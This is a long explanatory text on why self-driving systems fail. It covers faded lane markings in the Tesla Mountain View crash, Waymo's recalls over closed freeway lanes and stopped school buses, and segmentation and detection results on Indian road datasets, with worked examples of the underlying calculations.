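The Mountain View crash shows the limits of this remedy. The worn line was already 8 inches wide, twice the usual width, and people could see it. Four months after the crash, the state painted chevrons inside the gore. Tesla told NTSB that chevrons would not have changed what the installed software did, though they might help later versions. New paint might well have prevented the crash by making the right-hand line as prominent as the left, but it would eventually wear off, and it can't remove shadows or reflections on a wet road.

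### Software that relies less on paint

Tesla had an update ready before the crash. GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* reports that the update was designed to recognise poor and faded markings better. Tesla tried to send it to this car 13 times in the nine days before the crash, but each attempt failed because of a poor connection. A further update in June 2018 prompted drivers to put their hands on the wheel at once if the software detected unusual lane lines, or if it found no valid lane and there was no car ahead. The NTSB could not say whether these changes would have prevented the crash. The second condition would not have applied when the Tesla swerved, because it was still following the sedan.

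Engineers can also train a detector on its own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues took image patches that had misled a detector and blended them into its training images. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 points, compared with 1.2 points for other training methods. Zhang's method works only for the kinds of false line that somebody has collected or simulated.

A more ambitious approach is to learn the layout of the road from the whole scene, including kerbs, barriers and the movement of traffic. End-to-end models such as Tesla's current software can do this without a separate lane detector. In principle, such a model could avoid the gore because of the barrier at its end, even with no paint. But a model trained mostly on marked roads may still depend heavily on the markings. When Zhang and colleagues tested LMDrive, an end-to-end research model that uses a language model, it strayed from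 its path at a rate of 77.5% with the disturbances and 11% without. The test covered only eight scenes and doesn't show how Tesla's software would perform.

Waymo uses detailed maps alongside its live sensors. Such a map of Highway 101 would have shown that the driver's lane continued past the exit and that a barrier stood in the gore. But to use it, the car would have had to match its sensor readings to the map very precisely, because the gore's two lines were only about 60 centimetres apart when the Tesla began to steer left. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres.

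Maps also go out of date. If a road crew repaints a lane one metre to the right, the stored lane is immediately wrong. The weighting formula can then fail in the opposite direction, because a map that the software treats as accurate to 10 centimetres will outweigh a camera that has detected the new lines correctly. The software needs to detect the disagreement and give the map less weight. Temporary cones can create the same conflict without any new paint. Lane maps also don't help on roads that never had lanes.

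A car can also lose access to its map. Less than three weeks before the crash, the Tesla's driver complained that his cruise control had stopped working and that the car had displayed "maps not loaded". Service staff couldn't reproduce the fault, and the car's records show no such alert at the time of the crash.

Many driver assistance systems still depend on lane markings, which Shaon and colleagues describe as one of the main features these systems detect. A manufacturer can restrict such a system to roads with good markings, but Tesla left that decision largely to the driver. It warned against using Autosteer where markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous", yet drivers could switch Autopilot on wherever the software detected lane markings. At Mountain View the software detected markings but followed the wrong ones, so requiring it to detect markings could not have prevented Autopilot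 from being used there. The NTSB had asked Tesla in 2017 to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and in 2020 it classed the company's response as unacceptable.

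## Closed freeway lanes and stopped school buses, 2025 and 2026: repairs that did not hold

The car at Mountain View left its lane where the paint was worn, but fresh paint and an accurate map can also mislead a car at roadworks, where cones override both. In spring 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove into freeway lanes and ramps that road crews had closed. Waymo changed the software and put the cars back on freeways in June, but had to withdraw them again in November. In late 2025, it had also issued a repair to stop its cars from driving past stopped school buses, but those violations continued.

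### Thirteen cars in closed lanes

Waymo opened driverless freeway rides in California and Arizona in November 2025. It used the same software and sensors as on city streets and added tests on closed courses and in simulation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). Semafor's *Waymo's self-driving cars to operate on highways for first time* (2025) pointed out that freeways are in some ways easier for software than city streets because their signs and lanes are clear. But freeway crashes are more likely to kill, and roadworks remove the clear lanes while traffic keeps most of its speed.

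Waymo described the failures in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April 2026, a robotaxi in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five similar events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into a closed lane where construction was under way.

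Passenger Elliot Slade described a ride that May to CBS News in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. He said he saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up. Police chased it through the construction zone before it pulled off into a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. It told NHTSA that the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo didn't specify in the filing how many cars made each mistake.

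### Why cones and closure signs are hard to read

A camera or lidar can usually detect a single traffic cone, but it is harder for software to recognise a row of cones as a lane closure. If a crew places cones 30 metres apart along a lane line, a planner that treats each one as a separate obstacle finds openings about six car lengths long between them. To respect the closure, the software has to treat the row as a continuous boundary and stay on the open side, even though nothing solid blocks the gaps.

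But the software can't join every group of cones, because crews also put cones around a parked truck or a hole, stack them on the shoulder and move them during the night. Passing cars knock some over. Engineers can't give the software one layout to look for, and a network trained on many layouts will still encounter new ones.

A closed ramp can look even more ordinary. The closure sign may be at the roadside, while the ramp beyond it is empty, correctly painted and on the map. Nearly all the software's past data on that ramp supports driving on it.

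Bayes' rule shows how strong the contrary evidence has to be:

odds of closure after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if closed / probability of the evidence if open)

Suppose a lane is closed on one pass in 1,000. The software detects a closure sign at 90% of real closures and wrongly reports one on 0.5% of open lanes. It is therefore 180 times as likely to report a sign when the lane is closed, but a reported sign raises the probability of closure only to about 15%. If the software also detects a line of cones, which it does 50 times as often at closures as on open lanes, the probability rises to 90%.

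This calculation assumes that the two detectors make mistakes independently. But one truck in the next lane can hide both the sign and the cones, and darkness can make both harder to detect. A closure may also have only a sign or only cones.

### How another hazard can outweigh a closure

Software that detects a possible lane closure may still steer into the closed lane to avoid another hazard. Suppose a slow truck drifts towards the robotaxi, and staying in the lane carries a 3% chance of a collision with a harm score of 100, giving an expected harm of 3. If the planner assigns a harm score of 10 to entering a closed lane and estimates a 15% probability that the next lane is closed, the expected harm of moving over is 1.5, so the car moves over. If it estimated the probability at 90%, the expected harm would be 9, and the car would stay in its lane and brake.

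These numbers are invented, and Waymo hasn't published how its planner weighs such risks. But they show how the two causes in its filing can work together, because uncertainty about the closure makes the risk of entering it look small.

The June remedy had three main parts, and the example suggests what each could do. Better recognition of construction zones would raise the 15%. Giving closures more priority would raise the harm score, and a score of 30 would keep the car out even at 15%. Slowing down when the car detected a possible construction zone would limit the danger after a wrong decision. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistance staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone, and improved its handling of planned closures.

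Software that responds more strongly to possible closures may brake for cones stacked on the shoulder, or fail to use an open lane to avoid a collision. Uber added its one-second braking delay because of a similar concern about false alarms.

Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and had it on every driverless car by 29 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo told NHTSA that freeway driving restarted on 25 June, though some press reports say July.

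### The cars enter closed lanes again

Eight closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to the recall documents that Rivers (2026) describes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles singled out two events. On 5 November, three robotaxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 in San Francisco (The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The patrol was running a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly to hold back the traffic behind them. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes video of an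 officer swerving in front of the robotaxi to slow it down.

In a traffic break, moving police vehicles hold back the traffic behind them. There may be no cones or closure signs, and the lanes ahead can be empty. Software ordinarily overtakes a slow vehicle when the road beside it is free. The June update improved how a car responds to emergency vehicles when it detects that it might be in a construction zone. If that wording is exact, the improvement may not have applied on Interstate 280, because the DMV's account mentions no construction there.

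On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on all California freeways, calling it "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order covered carrying passengers and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, but kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Potter reports that Waymo called the events "largely isolated incidents".

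California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits entirely in 2023. This time Waymo could keep driving on surface streets, where it was providing more than half a million trips a week. New state rules allow narrower limits like this, which can apply to location, speed, weather or fleet size, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. To return to freeways, Waymo has to show the department that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

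On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall, 26E086, for closed lanes. Its software remedy was not finished, so the company's interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Rivers puts the recall at 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871. The smaller number matches the figure for the June recall and may have been copied from it.

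It is tempting to conclude that the June software simply didn't work, but there are other possible explanations:

- The update may have fixed the layouts seen in April and May without covering different ones.
- A later software release may have weakened the fix.
- Waymo added freeway service in Austin in September, and more freeway driving brings more closures.
- The June recall covered only fifth-generation systems. If sixth-generation cars were among those that entered closures in the autumn, they may have had different weaknesses.

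The published accounts don't give enough information to tell the four explanations apart. A count of incidents per freeway closure encountered, broken down by software version and vehicle generation, would help a lot. Under any of them, Waymo had put cars back on freeways without making sure they would stay out of closed lanes.

### The officer who went out of view

On the same day, Waymo filed a companion recall, 26E087, about intersections where people direct traffic by hand. It followed a crash on 8 May 2026, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes. A robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to, but cross traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

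Platform Aeronaut has a copy of a crash report from Austin that probably describes the same event. A Waymo car stopped where police were directing traffic, moved off once the cross traffic had cleared, and collided with a passenger car. The report gives its speed as 8 mph and lists no injuries.

Hand signals can override traffic lights, signs and the usual right of way. To follow one, the software has to determine whether the person has authority, what the gesture means and whether it is meant for this car. The robotaxi in Austin apparently did all of this correctly. It erred afterwards, when a truck hid the person who had told it to stop, because the instruction still applied. Uber's software in Tempe failed in a related way when it discarded Herzberg's past positions each time it reclassified her.

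A car that stores the officer's instruction and always waits to be waved on might block the intersection, because officers sometimes leave without signalling to every waiting car. The car needs another way to tell that the police have stopped directing traffic, such as seeing other cars obey the lights again or asking remote staff.

Waymo finished installing an update for this problem on 6 November, about six months after the crash, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

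### Why robotaxis drove away from stopped school buses

When a school bus in the United States stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm. On a two-lane road without a median, every state requires drivers in both directions to stop.

Waymo's cars often stopped but set off again too early. The company explained why in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed the software to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature had no known connection to the problem until the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

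With the new forecasts, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the path while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

This could have happened even if the new forecasts were correct, since a school bus that is loading children will drive on once they are aboard. The filing states only that the changes led cars to determine that they were obstructing a priority vehicle. A forecast that the bus will leave and a rule against obstructing buses could each be reasonable and still combine to produce an illegal pass.

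If f is the prediction module and g is the planner, the car's action in a scene x is g(f(x)). Engineers adjust g using the forecasts that f produces. If they replace f with a new version, the planner receives different inputs even when the scenes on the road are the same, so the company's own software update causes a distribution shift.

An update can cause this problem even when it improves the average forecast. Suppose engineers test two versions on 1,000 scenes with stopped vehicles, ten of which are school buses:

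| Invented example | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forecasts for 990 other vehicles | 900 | 950 |
| Correct forecasts for 10 school buses | 10 | 6 |
| Overall accuracy | 91.0% | 95.6% |

The new version looks clearly better on average, but it now misjudges four of the ten buses. Testing the prediction module alone would also miss cases where the forecast is right but the planner responds badly to it. Engineers need to run the whole system, preferably in a closed-loop test that continues after the car has stopped, because a test that ended once the robotaxi yielded would have counted these encounters as successes.

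An end-to-end model has no separate prediction module to replace, but repairing it can still damage behavior that worked. Retraining it on new examples can change any of its parameters, including ones that helped it wait for school buses.

### What the first school-bus repair covered

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded before the stop arm retracted. An Atlanta incident on the same day led NHTSA to open an investigation in October, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. That month, Waymo's engineers found the cause while looking into a rise in such events. They installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November instead of waiting for the next regular release.

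Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles that had all already received the fix. The company linked the fault to 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November. The fix stopped the software from prioritizing clearing a path for other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus.

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin's school district had documented 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses by late January 2026, and that a spokesperson said the violations had continued after the recall. On 19 December, more than a month after Waymo had finished installing the fix, a bus camera recorded a robotaxi moving through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to the bus. The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January.

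In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query to check whether Waymo's recall had stopped its robotaxis from running school bus stop signs (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA Investigates If Waymo Robotaxis Are Still Running School Bus Stop Signs*). The query covers nearly 3,000 vehicles. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to The Straits Times.

One likely reason is that Waymo's recall described a narrower problem than NHTSA was investigating. The recall covered cars that had stopped or were stopping, then drove on too soon. NHTSA's information request to Waymo covered any case where a car passed a school bus that was preparing to load or unload, doing so or just finishing, or that had its stop arm out. That would include a car that never recognised the bus as loading, or that classified the road as one where the law didn't require it to stop, even though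 neither is the fault Waymo fixed.

The violations also seem to have had more than one cause. Austin alone had reported 19 incidents before the recall, while Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because not every incident leads to a citation. But Blad also reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of those happened before the August release, the new forecasts can't have caused them.

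### Waymo's reply that nobody was hurt

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that there had been no collisions in these events. He said the cars safely encountered thousands of school buses every week, and that he was confident they performed better around school buses than human drivers. According to the recall filing, the sensors kept working normally while the cars passed the buses.

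Human drivers often pass school buses illegally too. Blad cites a survey-based estimate that they do so 42 million times a year, and some of the bus videos show people driving past alongside the robotaxis. But Peña's statement gave no violation rate per bus encountered for either human drivers or robotaxis. Waymo's safety board looked at human violation rates before deciding on the recall, but the filing doesn't include them.

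The absence of collisions in the 32 violations that Austin and Atlanta had recorded is weak evidence of safety. If a proportion q of illegal passes ended in a collision, the chance of seeing none in 32 passes would be (1 − q)³², which only falls to 5% when q reaches about 9%. The true risk is surely far lower, since very few illegal passes by human drivers end in a collision, but 32 passes are too few to show how much lower.

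Working sensors also solve only part of the problem, because a child walking around the front of a bus may be hidden until she steps into the next lane, much like the girl in Santa Monica. The law requires drivers to stop so that a child's safety doesn't depend on whether they see her in time.

### Ranking the rules of the road

Waymo made both repairs by changing the order of two priorities. In November 2025 it ranked waiting for a school bus above getting out of other vehicles' way, and in June 2026 it ranked construction zones above other freeway hazards.

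Driving is full of such conflicts. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) gives the example of a delivery truck stopped in the lane. Drivers shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but they also shouldn't obstruct traffic. Most people would go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do too.

With 20 priorities there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs that could conflict. A single fixed order would settle every conflict, but it would settle some wrongly because the right order depends on the situation. Crossing the centre line is usually reasonable when passing a delivery truck, but may endanger a child when passing a loading school bus. Both are large vehicles stopped in the road, so a change that makes the car more likely to pass one could also make it more likely to pass the other. Nothing published shows that this happened in Austin,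 but engineers should test for it whenever they make a car more assertive.

### Testing the class as well as the known cases

After a failure, engineers should replay the recorded scene with the new software, but a successful replay shows only that the software now handles that scene. The thirteen freeway events of April and May fell on three dates, so several cars may have met the same closure. Because the cars all used similar software, one confusing layout could mislead many of them. A fix might therefore prevent all thirteen events and still have been tested on very few kinds of closure.

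Engineers can create more cases by varying the recorded ones. According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, Waymo prepared for freeways partly with synthetic scenarios that varied its own car's behaviour, the actions of others and the surroundings. But varying a scene with a row of cones won't produce a police traffic break unless someone thinks to add one.

The number of trials matters as well. Repaired software that still enters one in every 1,000 closed lanes it meets would pass 100 independent tests without a mistake about 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure, on closures like those the cars will meet. Waymo said in May that its cars passed construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*.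 That figure doesn't separate freeways from city streets, where cars drive more slowly and closures look different.

A harder test would use types of situations held back from development, much as the ControlledShifts benchmark holds back unusual scenes. Engineers could develop the repair using lane closures marked by cones, then test it on closed ramps, traffic breaks and workers with flags. If it failed there, they would know it had learned only particular layouts. For school buses, they could vary the type of road, the direction of approach and when the stop arm comes out, and count any illegal pass as a failure, whatever the cause.

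Restricting where or when the cars drive can protect people before engineers have found every cause. Keeping robotaxis off freeways prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes, but makes trips longer. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school. That would have prevented most encounters with loading buses, but many people who ride at those hours would have lost the service. Austin's district was still asking for this restriction in late January 2026.

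## Driving on Indian roads: what datasets show when lanes and categories break down

On many Indian roads, lanes and traffic rules are an unreliable guide. Pedestrians cross wherever they can, people riding several to a motorbike ignore the lanes, and the tarmac fades into mud with no kerb. *IDD* (Varma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Indian Driving Dataset, a collection of labelled images of such roads. Its labelling is modelled on that of Cityscapes, a standard dataset of more orderly streets in German cities, so researchers can train a network on Cityscapes and measure how much it gets wrong on Indian roads.

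### How the Indian roads differ

The team drove in and around Bangalore and Hyderabad, on highways, city streets and rural roads. They chose 10,004 images from 182 drives, taking more from junctions and crowded places, and annotators outlined everything in them using 34 classes. The annotators first practised on Cityscapes images until they agreed with more than 95% of the original labels. Without this practice, readers could have mistaken differences in labelling habits for differences between the roads.

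The Indian dataset has classes that Cityscapes lacks, including autorickshaws, animals and billboards. Roads in Cityscapes have clear edges, usually with a pavement or barrier beyond them, but an Indian verge may be mud that a car can cross at some risk. The Indian labels therefore also distinguish between road, flat ground that is drivable but unsafe, and flat ground that a car can't use.

Familiar classes also look different. Motorcycles make up a far larger share of the traffic, and cars span more model years and show more wear. Most vehicle classes cover 5 to 10 times as many pixels as in Cityscapes. The Indian dataset has twice as many images, but that explains only part of the difference.

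### Training in one country and testing in the other

Varma and colleagues used a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. The score for each class is its intersection over union:

IoU = correct pixels / (correct pixels + missed pixels + wrongly added pixels)

IoU is a strict measure. If a bus covers 100 pixels and the network marks 100 pixels as bus, 60 of them correctly, the IoU is 60 / (60 + 40 + 40), or 43%. The mIoU is the mean IoU over all classes.

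The table shows results for the 16 classes that the datasets share, with some of the individual classes below the average.

| Class | Indian test, trained in Germany | Indian test, trained in India | German test, trained in India | German test, trained in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 classes | 34% | 70% | 49% | 76% |
| Road | 72% | 92% | 81% | 98% |
| Person | 30% | 73% | 74% | 81% |
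| Car | 58% | 89% | 85% | 94% |
| Motorcycle | 47% | 80% | 34% | 60% |
| Bicycle | 10% | 42% | 55% | 76% |
| Truck | 30% | 79% | 16% | 56% |
| Bus | 19% | 78% | 17% | 78% |

The German-trained network scored 76% on German roads but 34% on Indian roads. Some of that drop may come from the Indian images being harder, rather than from their differences from the training data. Comparing two networks on the same images avoids this problem. The network trained in the same country as the test images scored higher each time, by 36 points on Indian roads and 27 points on German roads.

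The loss was especially uneven for people. The Indian-trained network found people in German streets almost as well as the German-trained one did, while the German-trained network did badly with people in India. Training on dense, varied crowds may make people on a German pavement easier to detect, but the Indian dataset also had more than twice as many training images, which could explain part of the advantage. Both networks did badly with trucks and buses in the other country, probably because these vehicles look different there.

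The 72% for roads doesn't show how dangerous some errors could be. Varma and colleagues found that networks trained on Cityscapes often label flat ground beside an Indian road as road. A planner that relies on this label could steer onto a soft verge to get around a parked truck.

### Calling an autorickshaw a car

Autorickshaws don't appear in the table because Cityscapes has no class for them. A network trained on it might label one a car, which could affect the estimate of its distance. A simple camera system can estimate distance by comparing an object's width in the image with the usual width of its class. An autorickshaw is about 1.3 metres wide and a car about 1.8, so a mislabelled autorickshaw 10 metres ahead would be placed at 10 × 1.8 / 1.3, or nearly 14 metres. Lidar would correct the distance but not the forecast of the vehicle's movement, which also depends on the label. Cars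 in German recordings mostly stay in their lanes, whereas an autorickshaw driver may cut across to pick up a passenger. If he moves sideways at 1 metre per second, he is 2 metres from the forecast position after two seconds, during which a car following at 30 km/h covers 17 metres.

Autorickshaws stop being hard to detect once detectors are trained on local examples. *DriveIndia* (Kumar, Reddy and Rajalakshmi, 2025) presents 66,986 images collected over more than 3,400 km, mostly in southern India, with 24 kinds of object labelled. The researchers trained detectors to draw a box around each object and evaluated them mainly by average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the true box was at least 50%. The best detector averaged 78.7% across all classes. The next table gives results for some classes in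 the validation images, which the researchers kept out of training.

| Class | Examples in the validation images | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 11,959 | 94.5% |
| Autorickshaw | 3,242 | 94.0% |
| Ambulance | 20 | 78.0% |
| Animal | 135 | 76.9% |
| Pedestrian | 11,806 | 75.4% |
| Pothole | 358 | 49.7% |
| Unmarked speed bump | 41 | 45.4% |
| Pushcart | 29 | 39.1% |

The detectors found autorickshaws as reliably as cars, but did worse on rarer categories such as pushcarts and unpainted speed bumps. Rarity doesn't fully explain the low scores, because potholes, which often look like just a darker patch of road, scored far below ambulances despite having many more examples. The scores for ambulances and pushcarts are based on so few examples that they could easily change with another sample.

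Kumar and colleagues did not test a detector trained on foreign data on their images, so their results don't show how much the local data helped. Their images also included very few night scenes.

### Training on both countries

Fine-tuning a network trained on German images, meaning training it further on Indian ones, tends to overwrite what it learned first, so a company might end up maintaining one network per country. In *Universal Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, Kalluri, Varma and colleagues (2018) trained a single network for Germany and India. It used most of its layers for both countries but had a separate output layer for each. They trained it on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones from both countries, and reported better results than with fine-tuning or ordinary joint training.

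Separate output layers avoid a problem that arises when someone merges the labels into one list. Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Semantic Segmentation from Multiple Datasets with Label Shifts*, give the example of a person on a motorcycle. Cityscapes calls this person a "rider", while Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street images from many kinds of camera, uses "motorcyclist". Training changes the network's score for "rider" in proportion to

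predicted probability − label

where the label is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the network gives "rider" a probability of 0.5, a Cityscapes image contributes 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the same scene in Mapillary contributes 0.5 − 0 = +0.5. The two corrections cancel out and the network learns nothing about the word. Kim and colleagues solved this by grading the network only on classes that the image's own dataset uses. With a second change that links related classes, this improved IoU by more than 8% on a dataset that the network had never seen.

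More data from elsewhere doesn't necessarily replace local data. In *Multi-domain semantic segmentation with overlapping labels* (2021), a network trained on Cityscapes and Mapillary together scored 58.0% on BDD100K, a mainly American dataset, but 42.8% on the Indian one. That was its lowest score on the five datasets it wasn't trained on, though the scores are only roughly comparable because the class lists differ.

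### A score that penalises dangerous mistakes

Standard mean intersection over union (mIoU) treats mistaking a truck for a bus as just as bad as mistaking it for empty road. *IDD-AW* (Shaik, Malreddy and colleagues, 2023) proposed a score that distinguishes between these errors and tested it on 5,000 new images of Indian roads in rain, fog, snow and low light. IIIT Hyderabad's *IDD-AW* page lists foggy Delhi and the snowy hills of Manali among the locations. Labelling each image took 1.5 to 2.5 hours, so the full set took at least 7,500 hours.

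Their classes form a tree with four levels. Trucks and buses sit close together on it, while sidewalks and motorcycles are far apart. The distance d between two classes is half the number of steps along the tree from one to the other, which gives 1 for truck and bus and 3 for sidewalk and motorcycle. For each important class c, the safe score is

safe IoU(c) = IoU(c) − sum over every other class s of [ (d(c, s) / 4) × M(c, s) ]

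M(c, s) is the number of pixels of class c that the network labelled as class s, divided by the same denominator as in the ordinary IoU. For classes not marked important, only confusions with an important class count. Safe mIoU is the mean over all classes.

Suppose a truck and a motorcycle each cover 100 pixels, and the network labels 70 pixels of each correctly and no other pixels as either class. Both classes have an IoU of 70%. If the network labels the other 30 truck pixels as bus, the safe score for truck is 70 − (1/4 × 30) = 62.5%. If it labels the other 30 motorcycle pixels as sidewalk, the safe score for motorcycle is 70 − (3/4 × 30) = 47.5%. A score can be negative if the network mistakes most of a class's pixels for distant classes.

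| Class, all weather | Ordinary IoU | Safe IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 85% | 81% |
| Autorickshaw | 83% | 77% |
| Person | 76% | 64% |
| Traffic light | 52% | 27% |
| Sidewalk | 48% | 16% |
| Bicycle | 5% | −22% |

The average across all classes fell from 64% to 51%. When Shaik and colleagues counted only people, animals and vehicles as important, it fell only to 60%, so most of the drop came from mistakes involving the road's surroundings.

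The ranking is sensible but crude, because distance on a tree of category names doesn't measure physical danger. Mistaking a motorcycle for a sidewalk has a distance of 3, as does the reverse, but the first error could cause a collision while the second might cause needless braking. A pixel also counts the same whether it belongs to a child 5 metres ahead or to one on the far pavement, though detecting the nearer child is far more urgent for planning.

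The same images also allow a comparison between unfamiliar weather and unfamiliar roads. A network trained on Cityscapes scored 46% on them. Training on ACDC, a set of bad-weather images from more orderly roads, raised this only to 48%, but training on the original Indian dataset, which has no dedicated bad-weather images, gave 54%. Training on the new set gave 64%, and adding near-infrared images raised that to 67%. Training on Indian roads seems to have helped more than training on bad weather, although the original Indian dataset is also larger than ACDC. In snow, however, the network trained on the original Indian dataset scored 33%, below the 43% for the one trained on Cityscapes.

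### Lidar in dense traffic

Lidar measures shape directly, so worn paint and faded bodywork should affect it less. *IDD-3D* (Dokania, Abdul Hafez and colleagues, 2022) recorded Hyderabad traffic with a lidar and six cameras and labelled 15,500 frames with three-dimensional boxes. The average frame has about 14 boxes, but some have more than 50. Nearby vehicles block the laser, so most of the labelled objects are within 25 metres.

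The best detector trained only on this data had an average precision of 89% for vehicles within 10 metres but 45% for pedestrians, even though the standard for how well a box had to fit was looser for pedestrians. The likelier explanation is pedestrians' small size, which means fewer laser points land on them. A shortage of examples is unlikely to be the cause, because pedestrians had more labelled boxes than any other class.

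Pre-training on foreign data gave mixed results. Dokania and colleagues took a detector trained on nuScenes, a dataset from more orderly cities, and fine-tuned it on data from Hyderabad. It scored 78% on buses, compared with 59% when trained from scratch, but its score on pedestrians was 22% instead of 29%. For a second detector, pre-training on KITTI, another foreign dataset, lowered the score on buses and raised it on pedestrians. The choice of foreign dataset and differences in sensor inputs may matter as much as the country.

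The paper also reports results for tracking, which links detections of the same object from one frame to the next. The score was 0.472 overall and only 0.254 for pedestrians, compared with an overall 0.668 for a similar set-up on nuScenes. When a track is lost, the prediction stage no longer has the object's past positions, as happened in Tempe.

### What a falling score proves

Disorderly traffic does not necessarily explain the whole fall in accuracy, since different cameras, buildings and vehicles can lower a score on their own. *BDD100K* (2018) reports that networks also did much worse when they moved between Germany and the United States, although both countries have marked lanes and fairly obedient drivers. A Cityscapes network could not recognise an American traffic sign. The Indian-trained network lost 27 points in Germany, even though it was moving to calmer streets.

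Missing data explains much of the rest. Training the same type of network on local images more than doubled its score on Indian roads, from 34% to 70%. That network dates from 2018, and a model trained on millions of hours of fleet driving might lose less on Indian roads, but the newer network that Shaik and colleagues used still gained 18 points from local images. An engineer could reasonably conclude that improving perception on Indian roads is mainly a matter of collecting and labelling more data, and that pedestrians and rare objects are the hardest parts.

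However, none of these scores measures driving. The segmentation tests use single images, and even if a network labelled every pixel correctly, the car would still need a planner that could get it across a junction where nobody keeps to a lane.

Many planners wait for a sufficiently large gap in traffic. If vehicles arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, and the planner needs a gap of T seconds, its average wait is

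wait = (e^(λT) − 1 − λT) / λ

A planner that requires a 5-second gap waits about 5 seconds on average when a vehicle passes every four seconds or so. The average wait rises to 142 seconds at about one vehicle per second, a plausible rate where motorbikes fill the spaces between cars. A human driver in the same traffic waits about 4 seconds if he accepts a 2-second gap, edging forward and expecting somebody to slow down. The planner's long wait is an example of the freezing problem that Trautman studied in crowds of pedestrians. Better labels won't shorten it, because it results from the planner's rule about gaps.

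A network could learn to edge forward by copying the thousands of drivers who do so in local recordings, but like other networks trained by imitation, it would probably also need training in a simulator where road users react to it.

### UnsDrive: planning without lanes in a mine

*UnsDrive* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that planner design matters as well as data. It presents an end-to-end planner for open-pit mines, a very different setting from Indian roads. Haul roads there have no markings or kerbs and change as the digging moves, while slopes and stockpiles hide large areas from the sensors.

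Their planner divides the space around the truck into small blocks and checks how many recent lidar scans observed each one. Suppose three of the last five scans covered a block, and the network thinks it is 95% likely to be free and 5% likely to hold an obstacle. The planner multiplies both numbers by 3/5 and assigns the remainder to "unknown", which gives 57% free, 3% obstacle and 40% unknown. Each point on a possible path then has a risk of

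risk = P(obstacle) + α × P(unknown)

where α is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, the risk is 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.23, compared with 0.05 for a planner that ignored visibility. Training penalises paths whose risk exceeds a tolerance. On the move, the planner generates several paths without needing a lane to follow, and chooses one using a score that also penalises obstacles and unknown space. This is a learned version of allowing for what might be behind a parked SUV.

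In tests against recorded routes, the system's planned path was off by an average of 0.44 metres over three seconds, compared with 0.85 metres for the best earlier method. In closed-loop tests, the system reached its destination in 68.6% of drives, compared with 58.3%. Removing its three new components while keeping the same training data cut the success rate to 55.1%. Restoring only the treatment of unknown space raised it to 63.9%, recovering most of the loss without any new recordings.

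Zeng and colleagues did all of this in a mine simulator they built themselves, and even there the truck failed to finish almost a third of its drives. The simulated vehicles queue, overtake and give way, but they are mostly trucks and diggers following a routine of loading, hauling and dumping. At an Indian junction, the planner would also have to deal with pedestrians, animals and motorcyclists competing for the same space.

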